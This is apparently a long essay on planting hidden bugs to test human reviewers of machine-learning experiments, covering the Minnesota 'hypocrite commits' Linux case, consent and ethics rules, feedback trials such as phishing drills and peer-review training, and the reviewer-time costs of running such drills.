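Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the developers who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without telling them anything. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and these developers, called maintainers, decide whether to accept it. It's FOSS, a website about open-source software, explains that the researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, wanted to know whether someone could sneak vulnerabilities into such a project through "hypocrite commits", which appear to be improvements but introduce a serious flaw.

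The researchers sent patches under false identities in August 2020, according to a timeline by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list.

The researchers did not seek approval from the university's ethics board beforehand. The board later reviewed the study, decided that it was not human research, and issued an exemption letter. The researchers had argued that they were studying the process for accepting patches, not the behaviour of individuals. That distinction is hard to accept, because the process consisted of people reading patches, and the experiment depended on whether they noticed the flaws.

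The wider dispute began in April 2021, after other people at the university sent more faulty patches. According to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*, the submitters said the patches came from a new static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned submissions from the university. Another maintainer, Al Viro, told the researchers in very crude terms to stop testing reviewers.

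In their defence, the researchers said that they wanted to make Linux safer, and that once a maintainer approved a flawed patch, they pointed out the problem before anyone could merge it. In an open letter that April, they apologised for using maintainers' time without permission and said they had not asked because the maintainers would then have been looking for flawed patches. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* lists complaints that they had little or no outside oversight, wasted developers' time and possibly put the kernel's security at risk. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the flawed code reached the main kernel.

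The advisory board still had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the university because of the study, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed". It's FOSS reports that when the researchers themselves apologised, Kroah-Hartman referred them to a letter setting out what the university had to do to regain the community's trust.

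In the dispute over the later patches, maintainers who had learned of one hidden test could no longer tell whether a bad patch was an honest mistake or another test. A research team that discovered a secret drill might become just as suspicious of its colleagues' mistakes.

The researchers were probably right that a warning would have made maintainers more alert, but it would not necessarily have ruined the study. Houston's analysts knew about their programme and still reported recognising only about 6% of the tests. The researchers could have asked maintainers to agree to a few tests at unspecified times over the following year. Some would have refused, and those who accepted might have been unusually careful, but the result would still have been useful.

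In a drill inside a laboratory, unlike in the Linux case, the organiser belongs to the same organisation as the reviewers, the work is paid, and nobody needs a false identity. But without the reviewers' consent, the organiser would still be using their time and judgment for a test.

### A false Ebola case

A test can do harm even if people know about the testing programme. On 18 August 2024, the information technology department at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) sent a simulated phishing email, meant to teach people to recognise fraudulent messages. The email claimed that someone at the university had Ebola. ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training* says that it described a staff member who had recently returned from a trip, and that it caused panic on campus. UCSC published a notice the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), saying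 that there were no cases.

University leaders acknowledged an error of judgment. The department had also laid off staff that week, and a university spokesman told Lookout Santa Cruz that the layoffs were unrelated to the email.

The message was realistic, since criminals do exploit health scares. But people had to deal with the supposed outbreak as well as the suspicious link, and even someone who didn't click might have warned their family.

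An organiser should ask what a conscientious reviewer would do if they believed a planted result. In the medical experiment, a leak that raises a score by 2.5 points might lead the reviewer to ask for a rerun. But they might call a hospital if a planted result showed that a model already in use gives patients dangerous advice. A result like that should be planted only in a practice session, where everybody knows it is invented.

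### Can people agree to be deceived?

The main argument for hidden tests is that people can consent to them in general without knowing the details. Reviewers would agree in advance that some of the experiments they review will contain planted bugs, that nobody will tell them which, and that the organiser will reveal each bug soon after the verdict. Similarly, people who join a drug trial agree that their pill may be a placebo. They don't know which pill they have, but nobody has misled them about the trial.

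The argument against planting bugs is that any hidden test damages trust. The comparison with a placebo is limited, because a careful bug planter alters the logs, results table and write-up to match the bug, while a drug trial doesn't require anyone to alter a patient's blood tests. Reviewers who agreed to this might still start to doubt records they need to rely on, and colleagues who never agreed might rely on the altered ones. It is also unclear how freely an employee can consent, since refusing might look like an admission of carelessness.

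Neither the Houston nor the Linux case settles the matter. The Linux maintainers were reacting to a test that outsiders ran without their consent, so their anger doesn't show how people would respond to a drill they had agreed to. In Houston, the claim that the programme has support comes from the people who run it. A team could collect better evidence by asking its reviewers anonymously, before its own drills start and six months later, whether they trust the logs and would report their own mistakes. A marked fall in trust or willingness to report would be a good reason to move the drills into practice sessions.

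Advance consent and a quick reveal seem enough to justify testing the reviewer, but they don't justify misleading other people who may use the result. The risk of misleading them is a stronger objection to live planting than the reviewer's loss of trust. Reviewers who object to live planting should be able to choose practice sessions instead, without explaining why to their manager.

### Quality control and research on people

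The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. If psychologists expect a study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, they may not deceive people about it. They must also explain any deception as early as they can, at the latest when they finish collecting data, and let participants withdraw their data. This explanation is called debriefing. Telling reviewers "this experiment contained a planted bug" is only part of it, because they also need to know what the study is for and how to withdraw their scores.

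The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on human research, lets an ethics board waive some or all of the usual consent requirements if, among other conditions, the study involves no more than minimal risk, does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. A separate exemption for brief, harmless behavioural studies allows deception only if participants agree beforehand that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purpose of the research.

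The practicability condition is useful even for teams that the regulation doesn't cover. Teams have a reason to conceal which experiments contain planted bugs, because a drill in ordinary work can't function if reviewers know. They have much less reason to hide the programme itself, since the drill can still work when reviewers know it exists.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The invented team is doing quality control if it plants bugs to find out which of its own checks need fixing, but it is doing research on people if it randomly assigns reviewers to planting rates of 3% and 20% so that it can tell other laboratories which works better. Publication alone doesn't make a project research, because an organisation can publish a quality improvement project that was never designed as research. The same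 activity can also be both quality control and research.

Many private laboratories fall outside the Common Rule, which mainly covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. A university partner may still need approval, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors about ethics review of research on people. A team that might want to publish should therefore consult an ethics board before planting any bugs. The Minnesota researchers sought a decision only after their experiment, which was too late for the board to protect anyone.

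Employment law applies to a drill even if the employer calls it quality control. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A digital register of which named reviewers caught which bugs would almost certainly qualify. At a site with a works council, management would need the council's agreement or, failing that, a decision from a conciliation committee. The council could accept hidden bugs in return for limits on who sees the scores and how long the employer keeps them, but management could not lawfully keep the whole programme secret from it.

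### What scores may be used for

A regulator can attach consequences to scores, as the European Commission does for airport screeners. Its regulation requires an evaluation of each screener at the end of every six months. Screeners must be told their results, which must guide their later training and may count towards recertification. Operators of X-ray equipment must be recertified at least every three years, and the process includes a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work.

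The regulation's training chapter does not specify the score below which European screeners need extra training, so that threshold may come from other rules. Becker and colleagues note that the United States similarly has remedial training for screeners whose monthly score drops below a set standard.

A threshold is much harder to apply to reviewers, who see far fewer planted bugs. Suppose a team requires extra training for anyone who catches fewer than six out of ten. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% would be sent to training about 15% of the time, and one whose true rate is 50% would avoid it 38% of the time. With 100 bugs and a threshold of 60, those chances would fall to about 1% and 3%, but almost no reviewer will see 100 planted bugs.

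Errors of this kind are tolerable if they lead to an afternoon of useful training, but not if they lead to a smaller pay rise or a missed promotion. For decisions about pay or promotion, Buser and colleagues would ideally want a reliability above 0.9, which a small team is unlikely to reach. If a low score in ordinary work worries a manager, a sensible next step is a practice session with more bugs, much as airports combine a standard test with performance on the job.

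Paying reviewers a bonus for each planted bug they catch is easier to defend than ranking them by catch rate. Each bonus rewards a single catch, and luck tends to even out over several years, whereas a ranking judges people on a few events that may have been lucky or unlucky. But bonuses still give reviewers a reason to argue over what counted as a catch, so it is more important to define a catch clearly in the register.

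The safest use of the scores is to improve the review process. If seven of ten reviewers miss a planted leak because the agent's report doesn't show how it split the data, the team should change the report. If the team only trained those seven, new reviewers would still lack that information.

### Who has to know

A planted bug needs several people to know about it, and some of them should know more than others. For the invented team, a reasonable division would be:

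| Person | What they know in advance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | That the programme exists and the maximum planting rate |
| Owner of the experiment | That the organiser has altered this experiment, and how |
| Release manager, who decides when results can leave the team | Which experiments the organiser has altered |
| Person who checks the clean-up | The full entry in the register |
| Reviewer's line manager | That the programme exists; later, results for the team as a whole |

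The owner has to know because a reviewer may ask them about the experiment, and because they may otherwise build on the false result. They should also have the right to refuse, since the reviewer will think, at least until the reveal, that they let a serious mistake through. That impression could matter more for a new researcher than for the head of the team. Houston's police officers agreed before the Quality Division used their names, and owners should be asked first too. The release manager needs the list so that no altered result goes out before the organiser has restored the original.

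Junior reviewers need protection too. The organiser should tell them privately about a bug they missed and discuss it with the team only without identifying them. Managers who decide on contracts should not see individual scores, although this is difficult in a small team where the organiser may also be the manager. In that case, someone from another team could keep the register.

Drills might make it easier for junior staff to object. Telling a senior colleague that their conclusion rests on a data leak is awkward, but it may be less so if everybody knows the organiser might have planted the leak. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect would disappear if reviewers thought the organiser only altered junior people's experiments.

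The same uncertainty gives reviewers an excuse not to report a flaw. A reviewer might find a real leak, assume it was planted and wait for the organiser to remove it. Or they might overlook the leak and later claim they thought it was planted. The team needs a rule that reviewers report every serious flaw as though it were real, and that an unreported flaw counts as a miss even if the reviewer thought it was planted.

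The organiser must then answer quickly. At airports under the European rules, the software also shows a message when a screener raises an alarm and no false threat was present, so the screener knows at once that the alarm did not come from a test. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly conclude from this message that the bag is safe. The organiser should therefore reply to a reviewer with "we did not plant this, so treat it as a real error", because "this is not part of the drill" could sound like permission to ignore it.

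Owners may also be tempted to explain away a real mistake by saying somebody planted it. The register can settle this, provided nobody can change an entry once the review has begun. A mistake that isn't in the register is real, and the owner has to fix it.

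## What feedback reviewers get and whether it teaches them

After each verdict, the organiser has to decide what to tell the reviewer. Feedback can come immediately or in a monthly batch, cover only catches or also misses and false alarms, and stay private or go to the whole team. It can state only the result, such as "you missed a planted leak", or explain how the reviewer could have found the bug. In large trials with office workers and reviewers of medical papers, feedback and training produced at most small gains, but none of these trials involved reviewers of machine-learning experiments.

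### When to tell reviewers, and whom to tell

If the organiser reveals a planted bug right after the verdict, reviewers still remember which files they opened and why they moved on, and the organiser can restore the original experiment without delay. But reviewers tell each other about the bug, so the organiser can't use it on anyone else. Revealing bugs in batches keeps them secret for longer and lets the team see patterns, such as three missed leaks in a month, but by then the reviewers will have forgotten most of what they did. The organiser could get most of both benefits by revealing each bug right after the verdict and discussing the month's bugs with the team later.

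The best evidence for giving feedback quickly comes from the glass inspectors described earlier, who missed half as many faults after their feedback became faster. But the inspectors could see their mistakes in the glass, while reviewers usually need more explanation to understand a flaw in an analysis.

Sharing feedback matters because each reviewer rarely misses a planted bug. With a planting rate of 3% and a catch rate of 60%, each reviewer on the invented team misses about three a year. If feedback goes only to the person who missed the bug, those three are all that a reviewer hears about. If the organiser describes every missed bug to everybody, without saying who missed it, each reviewer hears about roughly 29 a year.

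### Three messages at the airport

Airport screeners get one message when they catch a projected threat image, another when they miss one, and a third when they raise an alarm but the software has projected nothing, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

The first two messages work equally well for experiments, because the organiser knows which bugs they planted. The third can't show that an experiment is sound, because the reviewer may have found a real error. Real bombs are so rare that a screener who gets this message about a suspected bomb was almost certainly mistaken, but real errors are common on the invented team. Each month the team reviews 194 experiments without a planted bug, and ten of them contain a real error. If reviewers catch six of those ten and wrongly object to 2% of the other 184, about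 six in ten of the objections that get the third message will be correct.

When a reviewer reports a flaw that wasn't planted, the organiser immediately tells them it wasn't planted. Once somebody has checked the objection, the organiser should send a second message saying whether it was a real error or a false alarm. Reviewers who get only the first message may assume they were wrong and object less often in future.

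When a reviewer passes an experiment without a planted bug, the organiser can give even less feedback. Telling the reviewer that this was right would be a guess, since reviewers also miss four of the ten real errors. Many such messages could teach reviewers to expect to find nothing, as feedback seems to have done in the visual searches that Caruso and colleagues analysed.

### What phishing tests taught employees

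Some of the largest trials of feedback on planted tests come from organisations that send simulated phishing emails to their own staff. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight such emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website. The page had a notice that they had failed a test, an explanation of the signs they had missed, a video and quizzes. The other half never saw the page.

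The training seems to have made things worse. Each half of the employees received about 59,000 emails. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions (4.6% of emails), compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions (3.7%) in the other half. The gap appeared among people who failed more than once, as expected, since nobody saw the training page before their first failure. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

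One possible reason is that the training page made people feel protected. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it "made me feel safe", and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This is weak evidence, because only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire. But if the organiser of a drill steps in after every missed bug, reviewers may similarly come to feel that somebody else will always catch the mistake.

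Lain and his co-authors also tested feedback on catches. Some employees who reported suspicious emails always learned whether they were right, while others heard back only if the email was harmless. Those who received positive feedback reported more emails. However, the comparison group without positive feedback included people who were eligible for it but had reported only harmless emails. Most employees whose reports were all wrong had made just one, so including them made the comparison group look less active. The result gives some support to telling reviewers about their catches as well as their mistakes, but it probably exaggerates the benefit.

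Warnings on the emails had a much larger effect than the training page. Employees who saw no warnings clicked on about 10% of the emails. Those who saw a short notice that an email looked suspicious clicked on 3.6%, and a longer notice that listed the reasons did not do significantly better. The company put these notices only on simulated emails, so some employees may have learned to recognise them as signs of a test. Even so, the result suggests that a research team should consider prompting reviewers during the review as well as teaching them afterwards. For example, the team could add a question to the review form about whether any test data could have reached the training set.

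*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. People in the four other groups who clicked saw training, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and was either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

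The training helped slightly. Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, and the rate among trained employees was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, Ho and colleagues found that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The choice of email made a far bigger difference. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, compared with 2% for one about an Outlook password.

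More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them, which makes the content hard to judge. The training about the specific email is the closest equivalent to a debrief on a missed bug. The average click rate was about 12% both with this training and with general advice. But half of the people who got the specific version spent no more than about ten seconds on it, so the trial provides little evidence about how well an explanation works when people read it.

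Among employees given interactive exercises, those who finished at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who finished none. Each additional static page an employee finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds. Neither figure measures the training's effect, because employees chose whether to finish, and only people who kept clicking could finish several sessions. Ho and colleagues argue that if finishers were simply more careful people, those who finished static training should have done better too, and they did not. This is a reasonable argument for having reviewers do something in a debrief, but it doesn't prove that doing so would help.

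The trial also showed that teaching people only when they fail leaves out many who will fail later. In a typical simulation, about 10% of employees clicked, so the rest got no training from it. Yet 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. A reviewer who catches one planted bug may similarly miss the next, so the organiser should explain each bug to those who caught it too.

A reminder may account for much of the small benefit of training. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study by Lain's group in which training helped a little, but no more than emails warning people of consequences if they failed again.

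Office workers can click a phishing link in a second, often in the middle of other work, and may not have been judging the email at all. A reviewer spends 90 minutes looking for flaws and writes down reasons. Reminding reviewers that flaws exist should therefore help them less than a reminder about phishing helps office workers, while explaining what to check might help them more. A team can also set aside working time for a debrief, so reviewers are less likely to leave after ten seconds. However, lessons may carry over less well between experiments than between phishing emails, many of which share a few signs, such as a mismatched address. A lesson about leaked test data may not help a reviewer whose next experiment has an unsupported conclusion.

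### Training peer reviewers

A trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, tested people on work much closer to reviewing an experiment. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers about randomised trials. The 609 reviewers who agreed to take part knew that the papers were part of a study.

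After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package for teaching themselves, and a control group got no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, with no notable difference between the groups. The later results were:

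| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Self-taught | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, self-taught reviewers found on average one more major error than untrained reviewers, or 35% of the errors instead of 24%. By the third paper the gap had narrowed to about two thirds of an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first paper's results and for making several comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers' scores rose faster, possibly from the practice of reviewing faulty papers. The papers also differed, so the trial can't show how much any group's skill changed over time.

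These catch rates may understate how many errors the reviewers could find. After finding three errors serious enough to reject a paper, a reviewer has little reason to look for six more. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was correct, but the trial included no sound papers, so it can't show whether the training also made reviewers more likely to reject good work.

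Of the reviewers who attended the training workshop and answered the question, 81% expected to write better reviews, as did 82% of those given the self-teaching package. Asking reviewers whether a debrief was useful is therefore a poor way to measure what they learned.

The *BMJ* training covered what editors want and general methods for judging a trial. It did not take each reviewer through the errors they had just missed, so it isn't a direct test of a debrief. Other trials come closer to testing feedback that gives only a result. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials, including the one at the *BMJ*, with 616 reviewers. In two of the five comparisons, reviewers received a copy of the editor's rating of their review. Overall, the interventions had no measurable effect on review quality, but results varied a lot between the trials.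 A better-rated review also doesn't necessarily identify more errors.

One of the five comparisons tested mentoring. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, suspected that earlier training had been too general and too brief, so they randomly assigned new reviewers to discuss their reviews of their first three manuscripts with a senior reviewer before submitting them. The combined results give no sign that mentoring solved the problem, but one comparison is too little to rule that out.

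Repetition might help reviewers retain what they learn. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests trying repeated sessions or a longer course because the gain at the *BMJ* faded. Gains also faded in studies of security training that Ho and colleagues cite. In some, quiz scores fell back to their starting level or below after four to five months, and in another the improvement disappeared after one month. A short monthly team debrief would provide repetition, but it is unknown whether it would keep reviewers' skills from fading.

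### Students and deliberately buggy code

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task in words, and an AI model wrote the code. If the code failed a set of hidden tests, the student saw it unchanged, and the researchers called its error a natural bug. If the code passed, the software usually replaced it with a version that failed the tests because of a small planted bug. For example, in a task to count the negative numbers in a list, one planted bug made the program count each negative number twice.

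When their first attempt at a task produced buggy code, students responded successfully to 89.92% of the planted bugs and 51.16% of the natural ones. These figures compare two kinds of bug, so they don't show whether students improved with practice. The planted bugs needed smaller repairs, typically four characters compared with 24 for natural bugs, because the software added one only after the model had produced a correct program. Pădurean and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a causal comparison of difficulty.

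Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined success. Students could edit the code or ask the model to try again. If they asked again, the researchers counted a success whenever the model's next program would have passed the tests before the software planted another bug in it. After a planted bug, the model had already solved the task once from the student's description, so it was likely to do so again. Among students who edited the code themselves, the gap was smaller but still large, with success rates of 92.22% and 63.33%.

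The students also didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because the software showed them a failed test and the instructions had warned that the model was likely to make mistakes. Experiment reviewers usually have no failed test to alert them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of silent bugs, many people never produced the evidence that would have exposed the bug.

Many students wrote that the exercise was useful practice in reading and debugging code. But the study had no comparison group without planted bugs, and it did not measure students' skill before the exercise, after it or months later. Pădurean and colleagues suggest both for future research. The results show that students can repair small bugs when they know from a test that one exists, but they don't show that planted bugs improve students' ability to find others.

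In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) randomly assigned 71 students to see either their own project code with a planted security flaw or a textbook example of the same flaw. In written comments, students described the flaws in their own code as more relevant and engaging. But the two groups' ratings of their own understanding and ability to fix the flaw did not differ significantly, and the students took no test of skill. Using the team's own experiments in debriefs may hold reviewers' attention better, but there is little evidence that it would teach them more.

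A burst of frequent targets helped airport screeners, but they were tested only right afterwards. The third paper in the *BMJ* trial is therefore the closest thing to a delayed test of whether training helps reviewers find planted flaws.

### A debrief on a missed leak

Suppose a reviewer approved the medical experiment with the leak described earlier, in which about 132 of the 1,320 reworded copies were of test answers. Telling the reviewer "you missed a data leak" would not help them find the next one.

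The organiser could instead ask what the reviewer checked, then have them run three more checks on a saved copy. The example assumes that the agent recorded which answer each copy came from and saved both models' predictions. The times are illustrative guesses.

| Check | Evidence in this experiment | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the line that selects answers to reword | It selects from all 10,000 answers, not only the 8,000 in the training set | 5 |
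| Compare the originals of the reworded answers with the test set | 132 matches, when there should be none | 5 |
| Score the 132 affected test answers separately from the other 868 | The old method scores 81% on both groups, while the new one scores 100% on the affected answers and 81% on the rest | 10 |

The third check shows why the leak matters. The new method got 835 test answers right and the old one 810. All 25 extra correct answers are among the 132 that leaked, so the experiment gives no reason to think the new method is better. The reviewer could have found this in 20 of their 90 minutes without retraining either model.

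If the agent didn't record the source of each reworded answer, the reviewer could choose 30 of these answers at random and search for their originals. One reworded answer in ten comes from the test set, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 does. At half a minute per answer, the search would take 15 minutes.

The reviewer should also run the checks on the clean version, where all the copies match training answers and none match test answers. Otherwise they may conclude that reworded copies are always a bad sign and start objecting to sound experiments. The organiser can then share the checks with the whole team, including those who caught the leak, and add the most useful one to the review form.

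To find out whether the debrief worked, the organiser should wait a few months and plant a different leak, such as one that puts answers about the same patient in both the training and test sets. Reviewers who catch the original leak again may only be remembering it. A better test would give half of the reviewers the full debrief and the other half only the result, then compare how well the two groups catch the new leak.

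A team of ten that debriefs half its reviewers could detect only a large effect. If each reviewer faced ten planted bugs in a later practice session, the debriefed half would need to catch about 19 percentage points more than the other half for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, even if all reviewers were otherwise equally skilled. The self-taught reviewers at the *BMJ* were only 11 points ahead of the control group on the second paper, so several laboratories would probably have to pool their results to detect a gain of that size.

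## What a drill costs in reviewer time

A drill takes time beyond the debriefs. Someone has to make the bugs, and someone has to review each altered experiment again after the organiser removes the bug. Teams whose agents write most of the code may have few hours to spare for this work. The evidence on how busy reviewers are comes from software development, where people check code changes rather than whole experiments.

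### How busy reviewers already are

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the code changes each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

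The company coped mostly by giving each change less human attention. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, though they wouldn't reverse a change if nobody noticed its bug. He and colleagues report the review trends but don't estimate how much of them AI caused. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the trends may be weaker at other companies.

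Open-source projects may have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of accepted agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. They warn that trends like this can reverse with reasonable changes to the analysis, such as changing whether the person who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

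Most of their study is about what practitioners say. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory largely by hand. Practitioners commonly say that a heavy load makes reviews shallower because people hurry and because tired reviewers stop caring. One wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading". In the theory, shallow reviewing also gives people less practice, so their skills grow more slowly. These are opinions, some from companies with a product to sell and some possibly written by AI, so they offer possible explanations but no measurements.

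Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, a range that includes the invented team's 30 hours a month (about seven a week). Since AI began helping to write code, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. Similarly, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to do, and 19% said less often. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and developers who were struggling may have been more likely to answer.

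An AI assistant may not free up time for a drill. Respondents who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up, although most thought it made their reviews faster and better. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers' overall workload rose after their projects adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. Contributors sent in more changes in the first month, which may be part of the reason.

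### A limit that motivation doesn't remove

Bastani and Cachon's work on pay asks what it takes to make people willing to look for rare errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, adds that "even motivated supervisors face a capacity constraint". If V is the number of items to review, L the time a proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available, the team can do its job only if:

V × L ≤ C

The invented team reviews 200 experiments at 1.5 hours each, which takes all 300 of its hours. To run a drill, it has to review fewer experiments or spend less time on each. If a drill took 27 of those hours and the team still reviewed every experiment, each review would drop from 90 minutes to about 82. The eight minutes lost are nearly enough for the first two checks in the debrief on the leaked test answers.

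Naito cites evidence from patent offices that cutting review time does harm. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were, on average, less likely to be valid.

If the review load grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. At the same growth rate, a drill that adds 9% to the load brings overload forward by about four months.

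Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. But a laboratory can tell its agents to run fewer experiments. Naito also suggests occasionally inserting known errors to check whether reviewers have begun to miss more. An overloaded team therefore has a good reason to run a small drill, even though it has little time for one.

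### The bill for six planted bugs

At a planting rate of 3%, the organiser plants six bugs a month. Suppose each takes three hours, including choosing the experiment, editing the script, checking the rerun, filling in the register and restoring the files. Reviewers do this work within their 300 hours.

The reviewer then spends 90 minutes on the altered experiment. That review is one of the month's 200, so it adds nothing to the total, but the team still has to review the clean version. The table also includes an individual debrief, a monthly team discussion and the one extra false alarm a month that the ideal-reviewer calculation predicted.

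| Work | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bugs and rerunning the experiments | 6 bugs at 3 hours | 18 |
| Repeat reviews of the clean versions | 6 reviews at 90 minutes | 9 |
| Individual debriefs | 6 debriefs, half an hour each for reviewer and organiser | 6 |
| Team discussion | 10 people for half an hour | 5 |
| Checking the extra false alarm | 1 check at 90 minutes | 1.5 |

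The first two rows total 27 hours, or 9% of the team's reviewing time, and all five total about 40 hours, or 13%. A team can skip the discussion or shorten the debriefs, but live planting requires the work in the first two rows.

The three hours are a guess, and the true figure depends heavily on the experiment. Changing one line and retraining a small model might take an hour of a person's attention, while an unsupported conclusion could take a day to write well. Computing costs are extra, and a large experiment may be too expensive to rerun for a test. In one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, one late test used three high-end processors for nine hours.

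The first month will take more reviewer time than the table suggests. Hundl and colleagues explain that the Houston laboratory studied each section's workflow, and how evidence reached it, before submitting any disguised cases. In *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023) argue that training staff with simulated phishing takes more time and money than is commonly believed. Planted bugs probably take even more time, because they require someone to rerun an experiment.

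### Would second reviews catch more?

The team could instead spend the same 27 hours giving 18 experiments a second review. If reviewers behave like the ideal reviewer described earlier, planting bugs raises the number of real errors they catch in the month from 3.2 to 4.1 out of ten.

Without planting, the other 6.8 errors are among the roughly 195 experiments that pass review. A random 18 of those experiments would contain about 0.6 errors on average, and a second reviewer who catches 32% of errors would find 0.2. On these assumptions, the team spends about 29 hours on planting for each extra error it catches, compared with about 135 hours on second reviews. Ordinary reviewing takes 94 hours per error caught.

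The result depends almost entirely on how reviewers respond to the planted bugs. The table shows how many more real errors the team would catch each month for each way of spending the 27 hours.

| Assumption | Planting | 18 second reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers respond like the ideal reviewer | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reviewers don't change their criterion | 0 | 0.2 |
| Instructions alone change the criterion just as much | 0 | 0.2 |
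| Second reviewers catch 90% of errors | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second reviewers catch 50%, and check experiments where missed errors are three times as common | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Planting does better than random second reviews if it produces at least a fifth of the ideal gain. It may not produce even that much, since a planting rate of 3% is far below the rates that helped people in experiments. The second row may be the most accurate.

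The third row weakens the case for planting bugs, even if reviewers do respond to them. Without planted bugs, an ideal reviewer who considers a missed error about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm will be as suspicious as one who considers them equally bad is at a 3% planting rate. If reviewers follow an instruction to weigh mistakes this way, the team catches the 0.9 errors without planting bugs and can spend the 27 hours on second reviews. Reviewers may not follow the instruction for long, but giving it takes so little effort that a team could try it first.

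Even a perfect second reviewer would find only 0.6 missed errors a month, because 18 random experiments contain so few. Choosing the right experiments matters more than the reviewer's skill, as the last row shows, but the team would need to know where errors are likely.

Skilled second reviews may also take much longer than 90 minutes. Kirgis and colleagues say experts spent "days on the review" when grading their agents' papers in depth, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. If a proper second review takes two working days, 27 hours isn't enough for two of them.

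The 0.2 may be too high as well. The errors that the first reviewer missed are probably harder to catch than the others, but the 0.2 is calculated as if the second reviewer were equally likely to catch either kind.

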